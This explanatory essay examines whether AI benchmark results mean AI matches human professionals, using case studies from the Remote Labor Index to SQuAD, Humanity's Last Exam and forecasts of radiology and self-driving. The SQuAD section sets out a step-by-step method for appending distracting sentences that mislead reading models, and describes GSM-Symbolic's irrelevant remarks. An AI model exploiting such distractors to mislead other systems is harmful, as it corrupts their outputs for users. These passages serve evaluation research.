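The RLI's projects come from the freelance site Upwork. They span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web design, and took professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they add up to more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. Each includes a client's brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's version.

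When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, so quoting the original 2.5% would now understate the best measured result by a factor of six. Part of the rise came from better conditions. Each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticised its work until that AI approved it or the money ran out.

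The Center for AI Safety gives examples of what the evaluators object to. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. Fable's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block without textures. A grader who looked only at the picture would have missed this.

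*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a larger project led by the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 tasks from projects that experts had already completed in 55 fields of digital work. By the team's count, GDPval covers 16 of these fields and the RLI covers 14. Scripts check most of the results against a reference solution. The team rejects proposals without a checkable outcome, such as "design an RPG game with monsters", but accepts the task of reproducing a particular game.

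The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully passes 24.0% of the public tasks. These fall into three groups:

| Group | Tasks | Fully passed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agents can partly do them | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| At least one from each field | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

The overall score depends on the size of each group. The hardest group contains the tasks on which most agents fail completely, so adding more of them would lower the score even if the agents stayed the same. The middle group is the best guide to digital work as a whole, though it counts each field about equally, regardless of how many people work in it. The collection also changes over time. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports 26.2% overall and 8.6% on the hardest tasks for the same agent, so anyone quoting a result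 should say which version it comes from.

Epoch AI tests models on its own work. In an October evaluation, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task to the AI (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%.

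Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a major finding about the models it was studying. Most of its work on the experiment may have been fine, but its conclusion was wrong.

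*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch's November tests of six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index therefore did not reflect a 17-point difference in how well the models did Epoch's work.

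### Why the same model gets such different scores

Some of the variation comes from testing different models. But Claude Fable 5 has taken three of these tests, and its scores range from 16% to 79%:

| Test | What counts as success | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | Experts judge the work at least as good as a professional's | 78.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam, partial credit | Average share of the available credit | About 40% |
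| Agents' Last Exam, full passes | Full credit on the task | 22.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the work, judged against a professional's | 15.8% |

The 40% is an approximate average over the three groups of tasks, weighted by their size.

Some tests specify the work in much more detail than others. A GDPval request supplies the context and describes the document to produce. One RLI client asked for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company but supplied only a recorded voiceover, leaving the characters, scenes and pacing to the designer. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

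METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has suggested a similar explanation for agents' strong results on MirrorCode, a software benchmark with precise specifications. It added that AI companies may already be training on similar tasks.

The kind of work also affects AI performance. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap between GDPval and RLI results to the content and context of the tasks. Many RLI projects require 3D models, video or sound, whereas GDPval has more reports and spreadsheets, which suit language models better. These differences probably explain much of the gap, since both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's. A shortage of time or money is a less likely cause because the RLI's conditions were generous.

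A win rate also measures how often an AI's work is judged better than someone else's, rather than how often it meets a fixed standard. An AI can win a comparison when both pieces of work are poor, or lose one with a report that any manager would have accepted. An AI that usually wins could still make an unacceptable mistake in one piece of work out of five. A win rate is useful for choosing between an AI and a freelancer, but an employer deciding whether to stop checking the AI's work needs to know how often that work is good enough.

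Partial credit makes the largest difference on long tasks. If a task has n requirements and the AI meets each one with probability q, independently of the others, it meets them all with probability qⁿ. For q = 0.95 and n = 20, the AI earns 95% with partial credit but completes only 36% of tasks without a mistake. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the difference is usually smaller. On the easiest group of Berkeley tasks, Codex earned 64.7% with partial credit and 38.1% without.

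The better scoring method depends on how the AI will be used. All-or-nothing scoring is closer to what matters when handing over a whole job, since a tax return with one wrong figure may be useless. But a draft that is 80% finished can save its author hours, so partial credit is usually a better guide to how much an AI can help someone who checks its work. Wang and colleagues recommend detailed scoring because a single mark for the final result hides how agents differ as tasks get more complex.

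### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

The effect of the standard is clearest when the same work is graded by two standards. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) did this for programming, giving 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use as it stood. It often had too few tests of its own, poor documentation or untidy formatting. METR estimated that fixing the code that passed would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, so the agent's work still had some value.

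A larger study in 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software fixes that OpenAI had filtered. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests, some for poor code quality and others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

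The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes written by people, all of which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To account for this, METR divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' approval rates were about 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests.

The agents may still have been capable of writing acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer whose fix is rejected can read the comments and try again. The agents also predate today's leading models, so the size of the gap may have changed. But easier tasks can't explain the gap, because the maintainers reviewed the same fixes that were run through the automatic tests.

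The 68% also shows why 100% is the wrong human baseline for work that people judge. A second freelancer given the RLI's projects would not match the first every time. If the two were equally good and the evaluators never called a tie, the second would succeed on half the projects. Fable's 15.8% is well short of that, but much closer to it than to 100%. Paying a few new freelancers to repeat a sample of the projects would provide a proper comparison.

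### Narrowness in tests of real work

The four projects that test whole pieces of work cover only digital work, so they provide little evidence about how well AI could do the jobs of care workers, electricians or shop staff. Most of the tasks also begin after someone has decided what needs doing and end before the client asks for changes. A good score therefore wouldn't show that AI can handle those parts of the work, which belong to many jobs and may be hard for AI. Scores can also be low because a test includes an unusually large share of video editing or 3D design.

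Epoch's tasks come from a single small organisation that studies AI, and a model that fails to meet its standards for charts and research articles might satisfy another employer. The choice of tasks can also make AI look less capable. In an earlier trial, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked three tasks that were meant to be relatively difficult for AI. Choosing tasks this way is good for finding out what still holds the models back, but the results can't show what share of the researcher's job the models could do.

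Epoch also removed a basic charting task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its own work. Dropping a task that AI can do biases the score downward, which is the opposite of what happens when the cases on which AI fails are dropped. If the charting task had stayed in with a score of 100%, and all tasks counted equally, Fable's average would have risen from 65% over 11 tasks to about 68% over 12, and the number of tasks it could take over would have gone from none to one. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, its evaluation could keep showing that AI can't do any of the remaining tasks, even as AI takes over more and more of Epoch's actual work.

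## Reading a benchmark on which AI has reached the human score

Passing the human baseline on a benchmark can be an achievement, but a claim such as "AI reads better than people" needs more evidence. A reader can check how many answers in the key are wrong, how much of the claimed ability the questions cover, and how well the system answers altered versions of the questions.

### SQuAD in January 2018

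SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, was once the best-known test of machine reading. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a run of words in the paragraph, so a system only has to mark where the answer starts and ends. It never has to explain anything in its own words or recognize when a question can't be answered from the paragraph.

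The test has two scores. Exact match is the share of answers identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring details such as "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the system gave. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough", exact match is zero, P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 67%.

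For the human baseline, other workers answered the test questions at a suggested pace of five every two minutes. The researchers took one worker's answer to each question as the human answer and compared it with the others' answers. Most mismatches came from including or omitting inessential words, as in the monsoon example. Human exact match therefore largely measured how often hurried workers highlighted the same words, and a system could learn which words they tended to highlight from over 87,000 training questions.

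| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People, as reported in 2016 | 77.0% | 86.8% |
| People, on the public leaderboard in January 2018 | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Alibaba's system, January 2018 | 82.4% | 88.6% |
| Microsoft's system, January 2018 | 82.7% | 88.5% |
| Google's BERT, October 2018 | 87.4% | 93.2% |

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft each announced that they had matched or beaten people on a reading benchmark. Both systems scored less than half a point above the human score on exact match and almost three points below it on F1. With about 9,500 test questions, each exact-match score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 points either side, so the leads could easily have been due to chance. Newsweek's headline was "Robots can now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk", but Microsoft's Ming Zhou said that people were still much better overall at understanding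 complex and nuanced language.

BERT scored higher than people on both measures nine months later, which made the narrow claim about SQuAD true. The wider claim about reading already had a known problem.

### Adding a distracting sentence

Six months before the announcements, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether SQuAD systems would notice when a sentence only resembled an answer. They altered the paragraphs as follows:

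1. Take a question and change some of its names, numbers or other key words, so that it asks about something else.
2. Invent an answer of the same type, such as another person's name.
3. Combine the two into a statement, and have workers correct the English.
4. Add the statement to the end of the paragraph. The right answer to the original question stays the same.

One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. The added sentence described a quarterback named Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a system that had answered correctly without that sentence changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

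Adding grammatical sentences to the paragraphs lowered the average F1 of 16 published systems from 75% to 36%. When Jia and Liang could add ungrammatical strings of words chosen to confuse a system, four systems averaged only 7%. People's scores also fell with the grammatical sentences, from about 93% to 80%, partly because the scoring took the worst result over several versions of each paragraph. With one randomly chosen added sentence, people scored 89%. The gap between machines and people therefore more than doubled on the altered paragraphs, even though people also did worse.

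These were worst cases, since few Wikipedia paragraphs contain a sentence written to mislead. But contracts and medical records often contain two similar dates or names, and a system that confuses them has misread the text. Developers also fixed much of the problem quickly. In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which added over 50,000 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. A strong system that scored 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one. By March 2019, less than a year later, the best system had also passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0.

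Distractions still affected language models in 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. One remark was that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, one of the strongest models then available. The study didn't test people on the altered problems, so it doesn't show how the models compare with distracted pupils.

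Today's models are much better at easy questions, but they still make occasional surprising mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, arranged in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated attempts, the top five's average fell to 85.8%. Across all the models, 73% of errors involved seeing rather than reading or reasoning.

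Even those figures make AI look worse at easy questions than it normally is, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. The results show that models still fail in rare cases, but not how often users encounter those failures.

Rewording a test's questions can reveal whether a model has memorised them, provided the new wording is no harder. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. When the new version described its subject indirectly, the accuracy of six older models fell by an average of 7 points. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because indirect descriptions may be harder to understand. The scores on the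 original questions are also suspicious, because DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29%, barely more than it would get by guessing.

### The ceiling set by wrong answers

If some answers in the key are wrong, a perfect test-taker cannot reliably score 100%. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the test-taker's true accuracy on the others, and m how often the test-taker happens to give the wrong answer in the key. The official score is

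$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

Someone who knows everything has a = 1 and m = 0, and scores 1 − e. Near this ceiling, a small lead can come entirely from m. Here is an invented test of 1,000 questions, 60 of which have the wrong answer in the key:

| | Right on the 940 sound questions | Matches the key on the 60 faulty ones | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 893 (95%) | 0 | 89.3% |
| AI | 874 (93%) | 30 | 90.4% |

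The AI passes the human score although it knows less. It might match the key's wrong answers because it saw the key during training or learned the habits of the people who wrote the key. Errors in the key can also hide an AI's lead. If the AI knew all 940 sound answers and matched none of the faulty ones, it would score 94%, and someone who took 100% as the ceiling would think it still had a lot to learn.

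*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al.) estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answered every sound question correctly would score about 93.5%, or a little higher because some of the faulty questions are only unclear. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) puts leading models above 90%. The often-quoted expert score of 89.8% is itself an estimate, based on 95th-percentile human scores on real exams where those were available and educated guesses for the other subjects. A model that scores 91% is therefore clearly very good at MMLU, but its 1.2-point lead is almost no evidence that it outperforms experts.

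A benchmark also loses its ability to distinguish between systems as their scores approach the ceiling. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions, and one disputed answer can change the order of two models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and says the old recipe for reasoning tests no longer works: text-only tasks, easy grading, a few hours of work and experts who do better than AI. It proposes giving up at least one of these. A test on which experts don't outperform AI can still compare models, but it has no higher human score for them to reach.

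### Whether the charts show that AI has overtaken people

Stanford's annual AI Index charts AI scores on many benchmarks against a human baseline. According to the 2024 edition, AI had surpassed people on several benchmarks, including some in image classification and English understanding, but still trailed on harder tasks such as competition mathematics. *Nature* headlined its report on the edition "AI now beats humans at basic tasks".

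The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to this step from benchmarks to tasks in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024). Her main point is that beating people on a test named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability. A name like "reading comprehension" records what the test's creators hoped to measure. She gives four reasons why a score can mislead:

- The test questions may have been in the training data.
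- The system may rely on its memory of very similar questions.
- It may have found a shortcut. One skin cancer classifier used the presence of a ruler in the photograph as a clue, because doctors had more often put one next to malignant growths.
- High scores may not go with good performance in practice in the way they do for people.

These are good reasons to doubt the inference, but they don't show that the conclusion is false. Each one can be checked. If a system also does well on new questions, without the shortcut and in practical use, Mitchell's objections no longer count against that claim. A shortcut in one test is also unlikely to be available in 20 others, so a system that passes the human score on many different tests has probably gained some general ability, though the charts don't show how much.

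Benchmark names are often vague. Bean and colleagues found that about 78% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, leaving only about 41% with a definition that most researchers would accept. They also found that just 16% used statistical tests to compare models. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel says that many benchmark reports don't explain how the developers turned the concept in the name into test questions. Without that explanation, readers can't tell what part of "reasoning" a score of 90% covers.

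Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks a benchmark can rank models reliably even when their absolute scores mislead. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. In *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Hardt (2024) lists annotators' errors and whether rankings hold outside the test among the subjects where the evidence goes against conventional wisdom.

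There is good evidence that a benchmark can rank models reliably even when their scores don't carry over to new data. The ranking of image classifiers barely changed on the new ImageNet photographs, although every score fell. An essay from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats this as the cleanest support for using benchmarks. Salaudeen and Hardt retrained well-known model designs from scratch on *ImageNot*, a dataset with very different images and categories, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Errors in an answer key usually lower all the scores, so they can also leave the order intact.

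Rankings are less stable when developers have prepared for the test to different degrees, which may be why Claude Fable 5 moved from last to first on Mercor's version of GDPval. Hardt and colleagues propose training all the models on the same practice material for the test before comparing them. Someone choosing a model usually needs the ranking, and could then rely on it more.

A benchmark can rank models reliably without showing where people belong in the ranking. Image classifiers learned from similar photographs, so changing the test photographs affected their scores similarly. People's ImageNet scores hardly changed, so people moved up relative to every model. The human line on the chart is therefore less trustworthy than the ranking of models, and a reader can accept both Hardt's case for benchmarks and Mitchell's objection to the headline.

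### Benchmarks built from questions that AI fails

Once models reach the top of a benchmark, researchers write a harder one, often by collecting questions that current models get wrong. This is a sensible way to measure further progress, but it introduces a second selection effect by replacing a test that overrepresented what AI could do with one that overrepresents what it can't. If a model can answer 90% of the questions in a field and a tester keeps only the other 10%, its score on the new test will start at about zero.

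Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known example. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created it because models were reaching or exceeding human level on MMLU and GPQA. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Phan and colleagues describe the selection:

1. Several leading models try each question. A question with a written answer goes forward only if they all fail. A multiple-choice question can survive one correct guess.
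2. Reviewers with graduate degrees help improve the question. They don't have to verify the full solution if this would take more than five minutes.
3. The organisers and expert reviewers approve the final selection of 2,500 questions.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to produce questions that stumped the models, and about 13,000 succeeded. In other words, experts who were trying to defeat the models failed about four times out of five. The launch scores don't reflect this:

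| Model | Used to select the questions | Score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design". *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects that this is unfair to the models used to select the questions. If two models can each solve half of all tasks, a test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails would give them 100% and 0%. The launch scores suggest that the unfairness was small here. Grok 2 took no part in the selection and still scored only 3%, so most of the questions were beyond the models of the time in general. The selection's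 bias against AI as a group is a bigger problem than its bias between models.

The press sometimes read the results as comparing that whole group with people. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* said that people "excel" at the exam and that the scores showed a vast gap, though it also explained that the organisers had removed questions AI could answer. Phan and colleagues list results only for models. Each contributor could presumably answer their own question, but someone who can translate an ancient inscription is unlikely to know how many tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. One person taking the whole exam might well have scored below 13%.

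Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* gives Claude Fable 5 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
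| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

Claude's lead comes entirely from the knowledge half of the benchmark and would disappear on a test of reasoning alone. The rise from 55.5% to 68% doesn't establish progress, because both the questions and the models changed.

### Why hard questions are often wrong questions

Selecting questions that AI models fail also selects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and models fail all 50 of them. If models also fail 20% of the 950 sound questions, which is 190, then 240 questions remain, and 50 of them are faulty. The selection has raised the error rate from 5% to 21% before any human review.

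Reviewers can remove many of these mistakes, but Phan and colleagues estimated that experts still disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. In a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18% after several reviewers had discussed each question with its author, but 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement.

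Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They judged 668 sound as written, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If those questions account for the whole improvement, they made up between a sixth and a third of the questions compared.

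The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used AI answers to help find suspicious questions. As with OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified, this method makes it easier to find errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them. The correction may therefore raise scores slightly too much. But even a smaller correction would have mattered at launch, when the best model scored 13.4%.

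Some testers refilter existing benchmarks as models improve. Artificial Analysis took CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. A model that matched that score on the 40 and solved all 30 of the dropped questions would score 84% on the full set.

### Moving the goalposts

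When a critic points out that a test is narrower than a headline suggests, it helps to check what they said before the result. Enthusiasts often complain that critics of AI move the goalposts by demanding that a system pass some test, then saying the test never mattered once it passes. Some critics do this, but others may have been saying all along that the test was too narrow to support the claim.

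The charge that critics change the standard after AI meets it mostly fails for SQuAD. It was clear from 2016 that every answer was in the paragraph supplied with the question, and Jia and Liang had published their tests with distracting sentences before Alibaba and Microsoft announced their scores. Critics who cited either fact in January 2018 were pointing to a scope error that anyone could have seen beforehand. Mitchell was also applying an existing standard when she criticised *Nature*'s headline in 2024, since Raji and colleagues had objected in 2021 to treating benchmarks as measures of general abilities.

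Phan and colleagues wrote in advance that high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but would not by itself suggest that AI could do research on its own. Critics can consistently repeat that caveat today, but those who presented the launch scores as proof of a vast gap and now say that exam questions reveal nothing about expertise have changed the criterion.

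Critics can also discover a flaw in a test after seeing the result. The ruler in the skin cancer photographs counts against the classifier even if nobody predicted it, because the criterion is still recognising cancer and the ruler is new evidence about whether the test measured that. A critic who raises this objection should accept the result of a repeat test without rulers.

It is not always inconsistent to take a failure more seriously than a success. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a system understands what it reads. They expect it to pass a reading test 90% of the time if it does, and 50% of the time if it doesn't, because of shortcuts. After a pass, the probability rises to

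$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 44\%$$

After a failure, this person's estimate drops to about 8%. A failure changes the estimate more than a pass does, but someone who treats the test as evidence has to raise their estimate after a pass if they would lower it after a failure.

The simplest safeguard for both sceptics and enthusiasts is to write down, before a result is known, which score on which tasks would change their minds and what they would then believe. A sceptic who said in 2024 that AI would have to settle a famous open problem in mathematics should acknowledge that it has now done so. An enthusiast who said that passing Humanity's Last Exam would mean AI could replace researchers should have to defend that inference before the score is known.

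## Forecasting from a milestone

People often use a milestone on a narrow set of tasks to predict when AI will reach human level on a broader set. For example, an AI system matches radiologists on a set of X-rays, and a forecaster concludes that AI will soon match them at their whole job. If AI reaches human level on the tested tasks in year T and on the rest of the claimed tasks L years later, the whole claim comes true in year T + L. A forecaster who uses T is too early by L, which could be six months or 20 years.

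A rough model of the lag is

$$L \approx \frac{d}{r}$$

where d is how far AI still trails people on the remaining tasks in year T, and r is how much of that gap it closes each year. If AI is 40 points behind and gains 10 points a year, the lag is four years. If it gains 40 points a year, the lag is one. A critic who shows that a test was narrow gives a reason to think that d is large, but this says nothing about r. The same criticism is therefore compatible with a long lag or a short one.

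Some claims also depend on more than the AI's ability. For "AI will replace radiologists" to come true, regulators have to approve the systems and hospitals have to buy them, so L has to include the time this takes.

### Radiologists since 2016

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

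A milestone seemed to arrive the next year, when Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) published a paper on the CheXNet system subtitled "Radiologist-Level Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays with Deep Learning". They trained CheXNet on a collection of over 100,000 X-rays and compared it with four radiologists on 420 others. CheXNet had an F1 score of 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low, largely because the radiologists often disagreed about which images showed pneumonia.

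The researchers acknowledged that the radiologists had no patient histories or side views. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the public dataset behind CheXNet and found that many of its labels, which software had extracted from written reports, did not match the images. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained similar networks, which did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons.

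Even a flawless pneumonia detector would have done only a small part of a radiologist's job. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Mousa also reports that US programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025. In the *New York Times*, Lohr (2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016 while using more than 250 AI models. Hinton told Lohr that his 2016 remark was too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

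Sceptics can misread these figures too, because rising employment is weak evidence about how well AI reads images. Hospitals hire radiologists for the whole job, and demand for scans has grown. Hinton was much closer to the truth about reading mammograms than about radiologists' jobs. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer images to read.

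### Driverless cars since 2007

In 2007, six driverless vehicles completed a 60-mile course through a mock town in California, in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They obeyed traffic rules and shared the streets with other cars. The first driverless taxi service open to the general public, Waymo's in the suburbs of Phoenix, began in October 2020, so the lag from a closed course to one real service area was 13 years. Many forecasters in between expected a much shorter one:

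| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began public trials in 2017, with safety drivers |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford shut down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
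| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides will be in autonomous cars within five years | People drove nearly all of them |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin's prediction came true in a weak sense, because it was only about whether ordinary people could try the technology. The other three predictions were about scale, and all failed. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several cities, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have there, so it was also wrong to conclude from those failures that driverless taxis would never work.

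### The first-step fallacy

Forecasts like these fit a pattern that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus describes in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with noticing in the 1960s that AI researchers treated early success as the first step on a path that led all the way to their goal. Early success does not guarantee reaching the goal, because the approach that produced it may stop making progress first.

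Melanie Mitchell restated the point in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which describes four fallacies. The first is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Another fallacy is that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. This fallacy matters for estimating d because the tasks left out of a test may look trivial and still be the ones where AI is furthest behind.

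The diagnosis is right that success on a first step doesn't establish that the same method can take the second, but such success doesn't rule it out either. The monkey comparison works only because no tree reaches the moon, and whether a particular AI method has a similar limit is an empirical question. Chess supports Dreyfus's argument. In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but its method was of little use for understanding language.

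A forecaster can look for a limit by testing the same kind of system on the omitted tasks twice, some months apart. The first result estimates d, and the change between the two results estimates r. If the score on the omitted tasks hasn't moved while the headline score has risen, the first-step diagnosis looks strong. In mathematics, scores on the omitted tasks rose very quickly.

### Competition mathematics came early

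MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school competitions. When it appeared in 2021, the best model scored 6.9%. That August, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of future scores, and *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compared them with the results. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected AI to reach roughly that level until 2025.

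On a benchmark of images that an attacker has altered to fool the system, progress was slower than the forecasters had predicted, so they were not simply too pessimistic about AI in general.

Forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, were also too late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked when AI would win a gold medal. The median answer was 2035 among superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, and 2030 among experts in the field. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI reached gold-medal level with 35 points out of 42.

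That result is arguably narrow. An Olympiad has six problems, all with known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. Research takes months, and nobody knows in advance whether a proof exists. Early scores on research-level problems supported this view. In September 2025, *IMProofBench* (2025) reported that the best model fully solved only 22% of them.

### Research mathematics in June 2026

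First Proof, a project led by four mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems that people have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes its first formally graded round. Four systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help, and 30 specialists refereed the proofs. Together, the systems solved seven problems. The best single system solved six, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives that system's score as six or seven, because it was borderline whether some proofs needed only minor corrections.

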